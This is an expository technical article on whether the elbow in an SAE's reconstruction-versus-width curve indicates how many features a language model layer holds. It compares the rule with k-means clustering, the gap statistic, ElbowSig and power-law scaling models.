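# Choosing the number of sparse autoencoder features by the elbow in the reconstruction curve

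## What is being chosen, and how the elbow rule works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, in the hope of breaking that activity into parts a person can name. They have to decide how many parts the SAE may use before training it. Some researchers use the elbow rule, which comes from cluster analysis (the branch of statistics that sorts data into groups). They train several SAEs of increasing size, plot how badly each one reproduces the activity against its size, and pick the size at the elbow, where the curve turns from steep to flat.

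### Activations, superposition and the SAE

Each layer of a language model represents every token (a word or piece of a word) as a long list of numbers, called the activation vector. The individual numbers can be hard to interpret. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

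A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features (properties of the input, such as "is written in French") than it has dimensions. The directions that represent the features then have to overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Two features, each present with probability *p*, share one number. The first adds 1 to it and the second subtracts 1. Reading a positive value as the first feature and a negative value as the second is correct unless both are present and cancel, which happens with probability *p*². At *p* = 0.05, this recovers about 95% of each feature's variance. The best linear readout recovers half, whatever *p* is. Rare features can therefore share dimensions with little error, so we can't tell how many features a layer holds from its dimension.

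An SAE tries to undo the sharing. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, train on OpenAI's models, an encoder and a decoder work in turn:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b)), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b$$

Here *x* is the activation vector and *b* a constant offset. The encoder computes one value for each of *n* hidden units, keeps the *k* largest and sets the rest to zero. Each hidden unit has a direction, which is a column of the decoder matrix. The decoder adds up the directions of the *k* units that were kept, each scaled by its value. Training adjusts the matrices and the offset to reduce the squared error ‖*x* − *x̂*‖². Bricken and colleagues use an older design, in which the encoder zeroes only the negative values. Their loss adds a penalty equal to a coefficient λ times the sum of the hidden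 values, which pushes most of those values to zero.

The hidden units are called latents, and their number *n* is the width, or dictionary size. The expansion factor is the width divided by the dimension of the activations. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on a layer of 512 neurons, with widths from 512 to 131,072, or expansion factors from 1 to 256. Gao and colleagues used up to 16 million latents on GPT-4. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input, which the TopK design fixes at *k* and a penalty controls only indirectly, through λ.

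An SAE's nominal width can overstate how many latents it uses, because some die during training. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not activated for 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, they saw up to 90% of latents die. With better initialization and an extra loss term that reactivates dead latents, they reduced the share to 7% in their largest SAE. A curve plotted against width may therefore flatten because there was nothing left for the added latents to capture, or because those latents were dead.

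An SAE learns latents, which are supposed to capture features. Older papers, including those by Bricken and colleagues, use "feature" for both. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) deliberately reserve "feature" for concepts that a person could interpret and that the SAE may or may not capture. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which applies SAEs to numerical summaries of places on the Earth's surface, still treats the two words as synonyms. This is harmless in most papers, but it is a problem when the topic is how many features a model has, because an SAE with 16,384 latents then has 16,384 features by definition.

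### Measuring reconstruction

Raw squared error depends on units. If every activation is multiplied by ten, the error of an equally good fit grows a hundredfold. Gao and colleagues correct for this by dividing the squared error by the error of always predicting the mean activation. Explained variance is one minus this normalised error. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports explained variance (0.9978) instead of raw squared error for the same reason.

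Suppose four activations in two dimensions are (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Their mean is (0, 0), so guessing the mean for every activation gives a squared error of 9 + 9 + 1 + 1 = 20. If an SAE returns (2, 0) and (−2, 0) for the first pair and reconstructs the second pair exactly, its squared error is 2, its normalised error is 0.1 and its explained variance is 90%. Another SAE that reconstructs the first pair exactly but returns (0, 0) for both of the others has the same squared error and explained variance, even though it has lost the vertical direction completely.

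Real SAEs show the same bias toward directions with large variance. Shi and colleagues cite a case in which an SAE used 593 latents for the neighbourhood of one high-variance direction, although scrambling that direction after the first token barely changed the model's output. Explained variance measures how much of the activity the SAE reconstructs, but a separate test is needed to show whether the model uses the reconstructed part.

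### The elbow rule and its origin

The elbow rule developed around k-means clustering, which places *k* centres among the data points and assigns each point to the nearest one. The error is the sum of squared distances from points to their centres. Adding centres can always lower this error, so minimising it does not identify the right number. Schubert (2022) argues against the rule in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means* but presents its rationale fairly. If the data contain well-separated clusters, the error should fall sharply until every cluster has its own centre. Further centres should then split true clusters and reduce the error much less.

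The elbow rule works well for six points on a line, at 0, 1, 10, 11, 20 and 21. The lowest possible total squared errors for one to six centres are 401.5, 101.5, 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0. The second centre reduces the error by 300, the third by 100, and the fourth by only 0.5. The elbow is therefore at three centres, which matches the three pairs of neighbouring points.

Pérez-Reche (2026), in *The elbow statistic*, turns this judgement into a number by dividing the saving from the latest cluster by the saving from the next one and subtracting one. On the six points, the result is 2 at two centres, 199 at three and 0 at four. Because the ratio has no units, it avoids one weakness of judging by eye. Schubert points out that the two axes of an elbow plot measure unrelated things, and that stretching either axis or extending the range of *k* can move the bend a viewer sees. Even data with clear groups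 can have more than one elbow. Where groups contain smaller groups, Pérez-Reche expects an elbow for each level of nesting, and the curve does not show which one to choose.

Writers usually credit the rule to the psychologist Robert Thorndike, who described it in his presidential address to the Psychometric Society, *Who belongs in the family?* (Thorndike, 1953). The credit is a little odd because the address mostly expresses doubt. Thorndike wanted to sort 12 Air Force jobs into families from ratings on 19 attributes, and he tracked the average distance between members of the same family. Every added family shortened that distance, and he admitted "I am stumped" about when to stop. He wanted a significance test for each drop but suspected that any such test would assume normally distributed data, which fits badly with the idea of separate clusters.

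His intuition was that a sudden flattening of the curve should mark the right number of groups. To test this, he built three synthetic data sets by adding random scatter around four known centres, then drew the curves, which by his own account "do not provide much support" for the intuition. Three small examples are weak evidence, but they come from the paper to which people trace the elbow rule, and he knew the correct number of groups in advance. Later work raised the more serious objection that elbows also appear in data with no groups.

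Raymond Cattell's 1966 scree test, used in factor analysis, is closely related to the elbow rule. The analyst plots the components' eigenvalues (the variance each component accounts for) in descending order and keeps the components above the point where the small eigenvalues begin to form a nearly straight line. The British Psychological Society's *Finding the magic number* also calls this the "above the elbow" approach. In principal component analysis, the two plots correspond exactly because each eigenvalue equals the amount by which adding that component reduces the average squared error. The scree plot shows these reductions, while the elbow plot shows the error that remains.

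However, SAEs differ from principal components in a way that weakens the comparison. Adding a sixth principal component leaves the first five unchanged, but doubling an SAE's width normally means training a new SAE, whose latents need not include the old ones.

The elbow rule can be applied to SAEs by treating latents as the centres and features as the groups. While the SAE has fewer latents than the model has features, each extra latent should pick up a missing feature, and the error should fall fast. Once every feature has a latent, extra latents can only divide features that the SAE already covers. This argument relies on an analogy with k-means, where each data point belongs to one cluster. The reasoning about well-separated groups does not cover activations, because each activation is a sum of contributions from many latents.

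### Three things a chosen width can mean

If a researcher finds an elbow at 16,384 latents and adopts that width, the strongest interpretation is that the layer holds about 16,384 features. Bricken and colleagues had a similar hope when they chose a one-layer model partly because it probably has fewer "true features", so a smaller dictionary might cover all of them. Shi and colleagues warn against reading widths this way. They treat the width as a setting, "distinct from the unknown number" of features, and say the large published widths describe the dictionaries that researchers fitted. They point to the release of Gemma Scope, an open collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, whose developers caution that many latents probably overlap and that 30 million latents would not establish 30 million features.

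A researcher might make only the more modest claim that 16,384 latents are enough for a stated purpose. Thorndike also suggested choosing a number this way. If an employer can keep records of no more than six appraisals per person, the number of clusters can be set at six by "administrative fiat". *CADENCE* (2026), which trains SAEs on a model of electrocardiograms, chose 8,192 latents and an L0 of 128 after a search that balanced explained variance, dead latents and the yield of interpretable latents. Under this reading, two different numbers can both be right. Schubert describes a data set of 25 generated blobs in which 8 clusters bring the largest structural improvement and 25 give the finest division, and he allows that either number may be useful.

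The width may instead be chosen for efficiency, on the grounds that going beyond 16,384 features reduces the error too little to justify the extra computation. *ELROND* (2026) uses this reasoning when it chooses "the most efficient point on this curve". Choosing a width this way implies nothing about what the model contains, but it requires a judgment about how much reduction in error justifies a given amount of extra computation, which can't be read from a plot of error against width.

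Whether the elbow rule is valid depends on which of these meanings is intended, and each needs its own test. If the rule is used for counting, it has to find the right number in data where that number is already known. If it is used to find sufficient capacity, it has to stop where performance on the actual task levels off, which may be earlier or later than where reconstruction does. If it is used to set a budget, it has to beat other ways of using the same computing time. An elbow is spurious if it doesn't correspond to any actual number of groups, components or features, but this label concerns only counting, so a spurious elbow could still be a sensible place to stop adding them.

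### Which curve has the elbow

People look for elbows in several different plots, and a bend in one is not evidence about another. The most direct plot for choosing a width shows error against width at a fixed L0. Gao and colleagues draw it at an L0 of 128. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* also varies width and L0 separately, testing widths of 512, 1,024 and 2,048 with 16 active latents, and 8, 16 and 32 active latents at a width of 1,024.

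Gao and colleagues say that comparing errors across widths is "not a fair comparison" even at fixed L0, because a wider SAE has more latents from which to choose its *k* active ones and so reaches a low error more easily. In their extreme example, an infinitely wide SAE has a latent for each possible direction, so it could reproduce every activation perfectly with one active latent without explaining anything.

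Bricken and colleagues trained a different kind of series, with six dictionaries of increasing width and the same penalty coefficient λ. A fixed λ sets how strongly activity is penalized but not how many latents are active, so L0 can drift from one width to the next. A bend in the reconstruction curve might then come from the width or from the drift in L0. The Earth study avoids this problem in its penalty-trained SAEs by retuning the penalty until the average number of active latents matches the target.

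A third plot, common in papers that compare SAE designs, shows error against L0 at a fixed width. It concerns how many latents should fire on each input, so a bend in it is not direct evidence of how many should exist. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who argue that L0 has a correct value for a given model and layer, use the word "elbow" for a bend in a plot of the average similarity between decoder directions, rather than reconstruction error, against L0. For SAEs on two small language models, this bend occurs near an L0 of 200.

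The last curve is the ordinary training curve, which plots error against training time for a single SAE. Researchers stop training when it flattens, and stopping too early can change the shape of the width plot. Gao and colleagues distinguish between training each SAE to the lowest error a computing budget allows and training it until the error stops improving. They find that the number of tokens needed to reach that second point grows with the width *n*, roughly as *n*^0.6 for GPT-2 small and *n*^0.65 for GPT-4. By that estimate, an SAE sixteen times as wide needs five to six times as many tokens. A researcher who gives every width the same number of tokens may therefore stop the wide ones early, which makes the right-hand end of the width curve flatter than it would be after full training.

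## Elbow rules applied to data with no groups

When many points are spread evenly along a line, the data has no separate groups, so a rule that counts groups should return one. Yet the k-means error curve for these points, which can be derived in a few lines of algebra, has a bend.

### The error curve of uniform data

The squared distance from a random point on an interval of length *b* to the midpoint averages *b*²/12. *Uniform distributions on curves and quantization* (2018) proves that *k* centres minimise the average squared distance to the nearest centre when they sit at the midpoints of *k* equal parts of the interval. Each part has length *b*/*k*, so the average falls to (*b*/*k*)²/12. Two centres therefore leave a quarter of the error that one centre leaves, and three leave a ninth.

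In his letter against the elbow rule, Schubert concludes instead that the error falls as 1/*k*. He calculates the variance inside each part correctly but then adds the *k* variances without weighting them. Each part holds only 1/*k* of the points, so each variance needs a weight of 1/*k*, which makes the total 1/*k*² of the original.

The slip matters because he builds a test on this baseline. His score is the square root of the observed error divided by the error the baseline predicts from the best smaller clustering, and he treats a score below 1 as a sign of clusters. Points spread evenly along a line would score about 0.71 at two clusters and stay below 1 at every larger number, so the test would indicate clusters where there are none. His own examples avoid the problem because they lie in a plane, where 1/*k* is about right.

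The reason is that halving the width of every cell takes twice as many cells on a line, four times as many in a square and 2^*d* times as many in *d* dimensions. Cell width therefore shrinks as *k*^(−1/*d*), and squared error as *k*^(−2/*d*). Schubert also mentions this rate, which Krzanowski and Lai suggested, as one that may suit the problem better than his own. The rate is accurate when there are many cells. With only a few, the error also depends on the shape of the region, as the exact values for a square show.

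| Centres | Error left, interval | Error left, square |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 25% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 11.1% | 39.7% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 25% |
| 5 | 4% | 21.2% |
| 6 | 2.8% | about 18% |

The square's entries for four and five centres come from *Optimal quantizers for some absolutely continuous probability measures* (2016), and the rest are direct calculations. Both error curves have an elbow. On the interval, the second centre removes 75% of the one-centre error and the third removes 14%, so the elbow statistic (the ratio of successive reductions in error, minus one) is 4.4 at two centres. In the square, the fourth centre removes 14.7% and the fifth removes 3.8%, so the sharpest bend is at four centres, with a statistic of 2.8.

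The bend at four comes from the shape of the region. Four small squares tile a large one, and adding a fifth centre reduces the error relatively little. For a rectangle twice as long as it is wide, the curve bends at two instead, because two squares tile it. A researcher who saw only the error curve could easily report four groups for the square and two for the rectangle.

### What automatic detectors choose

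Schubert drew elbow plots for five toy data sets: three well-separated clusters, three overlapping ones, 25 blobs, uniform noise, and a single normal distribution. There was a clear reason to expect an elbow only in the first, yet he found that all the plots looked much alike. He then ran several published elbow detectors on them, each with a smaller and a larger limit on the number of clusters. Four of the detectors work as follows.

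- Kneedle smooths the curve, stretches both axes to run from 0 to 1, and looks for the point farthest from the diagonal.
- The L-method fits one straight line to the left part of the curve and another to the right, and picks the break that gives the best fit.
- The jump method raises the error to a negative power, usually minus half the dimension, and picks the largest increase from one *k* to the next.
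- The curvature method picks the *k* with the largest elbow statistic, although that name comes from Pérez-Reche's later work.

Each cell below shows the answer under the smaller limit, then under the larger one. The limits were 50 and 100 for the blobs and 10 and 25 for everything else.

| Detector | 3 separated | 3 overlapping | 25 blobs | Uniform | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kneedle | 3, 3 | 3, 5 | 8, 10 | 4, 5 | 4, 6 |
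| L-method | 3, 3 | 3, 4 | 7, 9 | 4, 5 | 4, 5 |
| Jump | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 23, 23 | 4, 4 | 6, 21 |
| Curvature | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 38, 38 | 4, 4 | 3, 21 |

The detectors work on the kind of data they were designed for. All of them find the three separated clusters under either limit and the three overlapping clusters under the smaller limit. None finds the 25 blobs, and none returns one cluster for the uniform or normal data. The curvature method could not have returned one, because its formula requires a drop in the curve on both sides of the chosen point.

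All four detectors return four clusters on the uniform data when up to ten are allowed, probably because of the shape of the square. The curvature and jump methods also return four on the exact values in the first table. The jump method does so even though its power is meant to turn the curve for uniform data into a straight line with no largest jump. In two dimensions the transformed curve is only roughly straight, and its biggest irregularity is at four.

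Some answers also depend heavily on the range of *k* that the analyst tried. Suppose the error falls exactly as 1/*k*, and a detector in the style of Kneedle picks the point farthest below the straight line joining the two ends of the curve. If the largest value tried is *K*, that point is at the square root of *K*, which is about 3 for a limit of 10, 5 for 25, 7 for 50 and 10 for 100. Kneedle's actual answers were 4 and 5 on the uniform data and 8 and 10 on the blobs. On the blobs, then, its answer depended mostly on the largest *k* that Schubert tried.

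The curvature method fails differently, because it relies on a ratio of two reductions in error. When *k* is large, these reductions are tiny, and they are noisy because k-means often falls slightly short of the best clustering. Their ratio can therefore be large by chance, which probably explains why the method gave 21 clusters on the normal data and 38 on the blobs.

Not every rule for choosing *k* fails in these ways. A corrected version of the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes each extra cluster, returned 25 for the blobs and one for both the uniform and the normal data. The variance ratio criterion, which compares the spread between clusters with the spread inside them, also returned 25 for the blobs, but on the uniform data it returned 9 and then 20. Schubert notes that a person looking at the plotted scores could still tell that those two answers were poor.

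His test uses one data set of each kind, so it shows that the detectors can fail but not how often. Pinto, Marques and Lopez (2026), in *Drawing Lines in Psychological Space*, later found a similar contrast in six-dimensional simulated data. They generated 2,000 observations for each of several structures that psychologists might meet in questionnaire data. Random data gave a weak bend near four clusters, while data with five true groups gave a curve that dropped sharply up to five and then leveled off. A careful viewer could have told these two curves apart, so gradual bends pose most of the practical danger.

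Pinto and colleagues also checked whether repeated runs of k-means agreed, using an index that equals 1 for identical groupings and is close to 0 for unrelated ones. The index averaged 0.33 on the random data, a sign that the groupings might be spurious. But on a single normal distribution with correlated variables, k-means cut the elongated cloud across the middle in the same place every time, so the index was 1.00 even though the data had no groups. Checking agreement between runs can therefore rule out some spurious groupings, but not this kind.

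### The gap statistic

If structureless data produce a bend of their own, the obvious remedy is to measure that bend and compare. Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie proposed a method of this kind in 2001, called the gap statistic. Bies, Dabbs and Zou (2009), in *On Determining The Number Of Clusters*, set out its steps:

1. Cluster the data for each *k* from 1 to some maximum, and record the error *W*ₖ.
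2. Generate *B* reference data sets by scattering the same number of points uniformly over the range of the real data.
3. Cluster each reference set in the same way, and record its error *W*ₖ\*.
4. For each *k*, subtract the logarithm of the real error from the average logarithm of the reference errors.

$$\mathrm{Gap}(k) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\log W^{*}_{k,b} - \log W_k$$

A large gap means that *k* clusters fit the real data much better than they fit noise. The original rule picks the smallest *k* for which Gap(*k*) ≥ Gap(*k*+1) − *s*ₖ₊₁, which is the first *k* where adding another cluster raises the gap by no more than the simulation error *s*. This error is the standard deviation of the reference logarithms, slightly enlarged to allow for the finite number of reference sets. Unlike most elbow detectors, the rule can choose a single cluster.

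Published tests disagree about how well the gap statistic works on uniform data. Schubert reports that it failed to recognise his uniform data as unclustered, returning 14 and 21 clusters. In Pérez-Reche's tests, it returned one cluster for 99 of 100 uniform data sets in two dimensions and for all 100 in 20 dimensions. Tibshirani and Walther (2005), in *Cluster Validation by Prediction Strength*, had already tested it on 50 uniform data sets in ten dimensions. It returned one cluster for 49 of them, and for all 50 when they aligned the reference box with the data's principal components.

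Much of the disagreement probably comes from the selection rule. Pérez-Reche also tested a common variant that picks the *k* with the largest gap. On uniform data, the real and reference sets come from nearly the same distribution, so the true gap is close to zero for every *k*. The measured curve is then mostly noise, and the largest of its ten values can occur at any *k*. In two dimensions, this variant returned *k* = 1 in only 11 of the 100 data sets, and its other answers ranged from two to ten. In 20 dimensions, it returned *k* = 1 in 45 data sets.

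Schubert's answers resemble those of this variant. He marks them as changing with the random seed, as they would if he had searched for the highest point on a flat, noisy curve. His printed rule compares Gap(*k*) with Gap(*k*−1), whereas the original compares it with Gap(*k*+1). Taken literally, his rule would usually stop at two clusters on uniform data, so it does not explain 14 or 21 either. The 14 also appears under a limit of ten clusters, so that entry must contain some error. His result is weak evidence against the original rule, which did well on uniform data in the two larger simulations.

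Analysts who use the method need to know which rule their software applies. The R version offers several, and its source code sets "firstSEmax" as the default. Written descriptions also need checking, since Bies and colleagues print the original rule with a plus sign in front of *s*.

The original rule avoids false groups partly by being conservative, so it can also miss real ones. Tibshirani and Walther generated 50 data sets, each with four overlapping clusters in two dimensions. With the standard reference box, the gap statistic returned one cluster for every data set. Bies and colleagues show a data set with five clusters clearly visible in the scatter plot. The rule gives *k* = 1 because the gap dips after that value, even though the gap is highest at a larger *k*.

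The result also depends on the reference data the analyst uses to represent data with no groups. When Tibshirani and Walther generated two long, thin clusters running diagonally, reference data from a box aligned with the original axes led to the right answer in none of 50 trials, while a box aligned with the principal components led to it in all 50. Merigo, Anfossi and Chicco (2026), in *The Gap Statistic can be misleading*, describe data whose points lie on the outlines of two separate squares. With the squares close together, the gap at *k* = 2 was −0.40, although a negative value is supposed to suggest overlapping clusters or outliers. Smaller squares, farther apart, gave +0.11. Points on an outline are farther from one another than points that fill a box, so uniform reference data can look tighter than two separate groups. This finding concerns the sign of the gap at one value of *k*,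 whereas the original rule compares gaps at neighbouring values, and Merigo and colleagues did not set out to test how well that rule chooses *k*.

### ElbowSig

Pérez-Reche's method, ElbowSig, also uses a reference for comparison, but applies it to the bend itself. It computes the elbow statistic, which gave wrong results on Schubert's normal data when the curvature method used it alone. ElbowSig instead compares the statistic with how large it would be on structureless data before treating a peak as meaningful.

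Part of the answer comes from the error curve for uniform data. If the error falls as *k*^(−2/*D*) in *D* dimensions, its slope is proportional to *k*^(−2/*D*−1). Dividing the rate at which the slope changes by the slope itself gives the expected statistic when both the number of points and *k* are large:

$$\delta_k \approx \frac{1 + 2/D}{k}$$

For data with no groups, the formula predicts a statistic of 3/*k* on a line, 2/*k* in a plane, and close to 1/*k* in many dimensions. A statistic of 0.5 in a plane is therefore ordinary for four clusters but surprising for 20. The formula is only a rough guide for small *k*. For two clusters on a line, it predicts 1.5, but the exact value is 4.4.

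ElbowSig therefore uses simulation to set its thresholds. It computes the elbow statistic of the real data at every *k*, then does the same for many reference data sets of equal size (200 in Pérez-Reche's main tests). It draws the reference points uniformly, either over the range of each variable or over a box aligned with the principal components. The p-value at each *k* is the share of reference sets whose statistic is at least as large as the real one. If 3 of 200 reference curves bend at least as sharply at five clusters as the real curve, the p-value there is 0.015.

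A researcher who tests nine values of *k* has nine chances of a false alarm, so Pérez-Reche offers two thresholds. The first limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% at each *k* separately. The second accounts for the whole search by using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the values of *k* it flags.

He tested both methods on uniform and normal data in 2 and 20 dimensions, with 100 data sets per setting and allowing up to ten clusters. The table shows how many of the 100 data sets in each setting led to a false report of at least one grouping.

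| Data | Reference box | Each *k* separately | Whole search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 2 dimensions | Original axes | 22 | 3 |
| Normal, 2 dimensions | Original axes | 24 | 10 |
| Normal, 2 dimensions | Principal components | 18 | 6 |
| Uniform, 20 dimensions | Original axes | 28 | 9 |
| Normal, 20 dimensions | Original axes | 25 | 9 |
| Normal, 20 dimensions | Principal components | 6 | 0 |

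With the separate thresholds, a researcher who accepts any significant elbow will find a false one in about a quarter of data sets with no groups, in most of these settings. Correcting for the whole search lowers the average error rate to about 6%, close to the intended 5%, although the rate is 9% or 10% in three settings. This is a large improvement on picking the highest peak, which always reports an elbow even when the data have no groups.

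ElbowSig also has to find groups when they exist. With five well-separated normal clusters in 20 dimensions, both thresholds flagged five in all 100 data sets. With three clusters in two dimensions, where random placement sometimes made them overlap, the corrected threshold flagged three in 80 data sets. It flagged two in 25, often because two clusters had merged into one group.

When real clusters are present, the original gap rule finds the true number about as often as ElbowSig, although Pérez-Reche argues that it does much worse. In his tests on four kinds of clustered data, with 100 data sets of each kind, the gap rule returned the right number in 81, 99, 69 and 100 data sets, and the corrected ElbowSig flagged it in 80, 99, 69 and 100. ElbowSig's advantage is that it can report several levels of grouping, with a p-value for each, while the gap rule gives a single number.

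With 200 reference sets and ten values of *k*, this method requires 2,000 extra clusterings, which take modest compute. Applying it to ten SAE widths would require 2,000 extra training runs, which would take a very large amount of compute.

### Why the bend fades in high dimensions

Nearly all the examples above have between one and 20 dimensions, but the layer Bricken and colleagues studied has 512 neurons. Pérez-Reche shows that the k-means elbow in structureless data disappears as the dimension grows, if the number of points stays fixed.

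A group of *n* random points in *D* dimensions, with variance σ² in each coordinate, has an expected squared error of (*n* − 1)*D*σ² around its own mean. This is *D*σ² less than *nD*σ² because the mean is calculated from the same points. Dividing *N* such points into *k* groups at random gives a total expected error of (*N* − *k*)*D*σ². In a plane, k-means achieves a much lower error by grouping neighbours. In very high dimensions, random points are all about equally far apart, so there are no close neighbours to group. The error then falls by the same amount with each added cluster, and the curve is a straight line. Pérez-Reche confirmed this with 30 uniform points divided into three clusters, where the average elbow statistic shrank toward zero as he added dimensions.

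The result applies only to methods that assign each point to one cluster. For mixture models, which let a point belong partly to several clusters, his formula gives a limit near 1/*k* instead of zero.

It also depends on having few points relative to the number of dimensions, whereas SAE researchers usually have many millions of training tokens. With that many points, the (1 + 2/*D*)/*k* baseline applies. As the dimension grows, this baseline approaches 1/*k*, and the bend becomes very shallow but does not disappear.

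For data spread evenly through a *D*-dimensional cube, the curve gets shallower as *D* grows. Cutting the cube in half across one axis removes three quarters of the error along that axis and none along the others, so the total error falls by a fraction 3/(4*D*). That is 75% on a line, 37.5% in a square and about 0.15% in 512 dimensions. Each further doubling of *k* that cuts the cells across a new axis removes the same amount, so in 512 dimensions the curve would look flat on a vertical axis that starts at zero.

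A curve that falls by the same amount each time *k* doubles still bends when plotted against *k* itself. If *k* runs up to 100, the point farthest from the line joining the two ends is at 21 or 22. An analyst who looks at the actual size of the total drop can see that it is tiny, which gives some protection against this spurious elbow. A detector that rescales both axes to run from 0 to 1 discards that information, so someone who relies on it has no such protection.

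In high dimensions, missing real groups can be the bigger risk. Tibshirani and Walther generated three clusters in 1,000 dimensions that differed in only 100 of them. The gap statistic returned three clusters in 8 of 50 trials and only one cluster in 30 trials. Tibshirani and Walther's own method, which checks whether clusters found in one half of the data predict those in the other half, returned three in every trial, so the clusters were detectable.

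The low-dimensional examples are still somewhat relevant, because activations do not spread evenly in all directions. If a few directions carry most of the variance, k-means will mostly divide the data along those, and the error curve may bend as it would in low dimensions. Neither the *k*^(−2/*D*) curve nor the straight line is a baseline for SAEs, because SAEs rebuild a point by adding several directions together.

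## The expected shape of an autoencoder's reconstruction curve

The k-means baselines do not apply to SAEs, so an SAE's error curve needs a separate model. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) provides one in which the SAE divides a limited number of latents among the features. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) had used the same mathematics to explain why neural networks' error falls smoothly as they grow.

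### Dividing latents among features

The model assumes that each activation is a sum of a few features, and that feature *i* is present in a fraction *p*ᵢ of activations. Each latent serves only one feature, and different features occupy perpendicular parts of the activation space. Errors on different features then simply add up, so the expected loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

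where *N* is the width, *n*ᵢ is the number of latents that feature *i* receives, and *L*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ) is the loss on that feature when it is present. The best SAE divides its *N* latents in whatever way makes the total smallest.

The assumption that features are perpendicular is strong. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 perpendicular directions, and a network with superposition represents more features than that. Michaud and colleagues know that real features break the assumption, but they make it for convenience. Their model of the curve is therefore a guide to its shape and cannot predict its exact values.

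In the simplest case, every feature is either present at a fixed strength or absent, so one latent is enough to reconstruct it. The best SAE with *N* latents gives one to each of the *N* most common features, and its remaining error is the combined frequency of all the others. If the frequencies fall as *i*^(−(1+α)), where *i* is the feature's rank, then summing them beyond rank *N* gives a remaining error roughly proportional to *N*^(−α).

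With α = 0.5, the hundredth feature is a thousandth as common as the first, and each doubling of the width removes about 29% of the remaining error. Because that percentage is the same at every width, the curve has no elbow, even though every latent in this SAE matches exactly one real feature, which is the best case for counting features.

The elbow rule hardly works better when the number of features is finite. With exactly 10,000 features, the error reaches zero at 10,000 latents and stays there. But if α = 0.5, the last feature accounts for only about one part in 2.6 million of the original error, so the corner would be too small to see on a plot. If all 10,000 features were equally common, each latent would remove the same amount of error. The curve would then fall in a straight line to zero at 10,000 latents, and the elbow rule would correctly give 10,000.

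The elbow rule therefore needs features to be similarly important, not just countable. Similar importance seems unlikely in language, where some concepts are far more common than others. Michaud and colleagues cite earlier work on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in which SAEs learned concepts approximately in order of frequency.

### Features that vary continuously

Some features have more than two states. The day of the week, for example, may correspond to a position on a circle in activation space. Researchers call such a feature a feature manifold. To see how SAEs handle one, Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs of different widths on points from a circle. In the wider SAEs, each latent responded to a shorter arc, which is called tiling. The loss kept falling slightly as the number of latents used for the circle grew into the dozens.

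Much of this gain probably came from the sparsity penalty, since these SAEs used the older design that penalises the sum of the latents' values. Four latents pointing up, down, left and right can rebuild every point on the circle almost exactly. A point at 45 degrees needs two of them, each with a value of 0.71, for a sum of 1.41. A new latent in that exact direction needs a value of only 1, so adding it lowers the penalty but hardly changes the reconstruction. In a TopK SAE with only one active latent available for the circle, finer tiling would lower the reconstruction error itself. The effect of manifolds on a reconstruction curve therefore depends on the SAE's design.

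To keep the mathematics simple, Michaud and colleagues then assume that the loss on every feature falls as *n*^(−β) when it receives *n* latents. In the best division, the last latent on each feature saves the same amount, because otherwise moving a latent would help. The saving from one more latent on feature *i* is proportional to *p*ᵢ*n*ᵢ^(−(1+β)). Setting this equal across features gives

$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$$

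Common features get many latents and rarer ones get fewer. Features past the rank where the formula gives less than one latent get none, so the SAE never learns them. The outcome depends on which of the two exponents is smaller.

| | α smaller than β | β smaller than α |
|---|---|---|
| Loss falls as | *N*^(−α) | *N*^(−β) |
| Features discovered grow as | *N* | *N*^((1+β)/(1+α)) |
| Main use of extra latents | Finding rarer features | Tiling common manifolds |

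With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the number of features discovered grows as *N*^0.7, so an SAE ten times as wide finds only five times as many. Even when the two exponents are equal, the number of features discovered grows more slowly than the SAE's width. In Brill's version of the model, a million units of capacity would then cover only about 90,000 clusters of data, which play the role of features.

The loss follows a power law in both regimes, so a researcher can't tell from the curve alone which regime applies. A measured exponent of 0.2 could be α, in which case extra latents capture new features, or β, in which case most of them divide up manifolds that the SAE already covers.

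Michaud and colleagues also simulated a case in which the most common feature was a manifold and the rest were on-or-off features with α = 0.5. When β was much smaller than α, a simulated SAE with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features. This result is easy to check by assigning each new latent to either the manifold or the most common undiscovered feature, whichever reduces the loss more. This calculation gives the following values for β = 0.05.

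| Latents | Features discovered | Share of latents on the manifold |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 540 | 46% |
| 1 million | 108,000 | 89% |
| 100 million | 2.9 million | 97% |

The total loss falls by 38% from the first row to the second, and by another 22% from the second to the third. It declines smoothly even as nearly all the new latents go to a single feature.

The simulation assumes that the loss keeps falling as a manifold is given more latents, but whether it does depends on the manifold's shape. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on the surfaces of hollow spheres in various dimensions. For the higher-dimensional spheres, the loss kept falling up to at least 10,000 latents, and in six to eight dimensions β was about 0.05. When they let the distance from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2, as it would if a feature could be present weakly or strongly, the loss levelled off at about two latents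 per dimension, one for each direction along each axis.

They consider varying strength more realistic, and call this result probably the strongest argument against runaway tiling. Varying strength also produces a clear elbow, but the elbow's location doesn't give the number of features. A circle of varying strength is one feature in two dimensions, and its curve would flatten at about four latents. In a model with many such features of very unequal frequency, the separate elbows would blur into a curve that again falls roughly as *N*^(−α).

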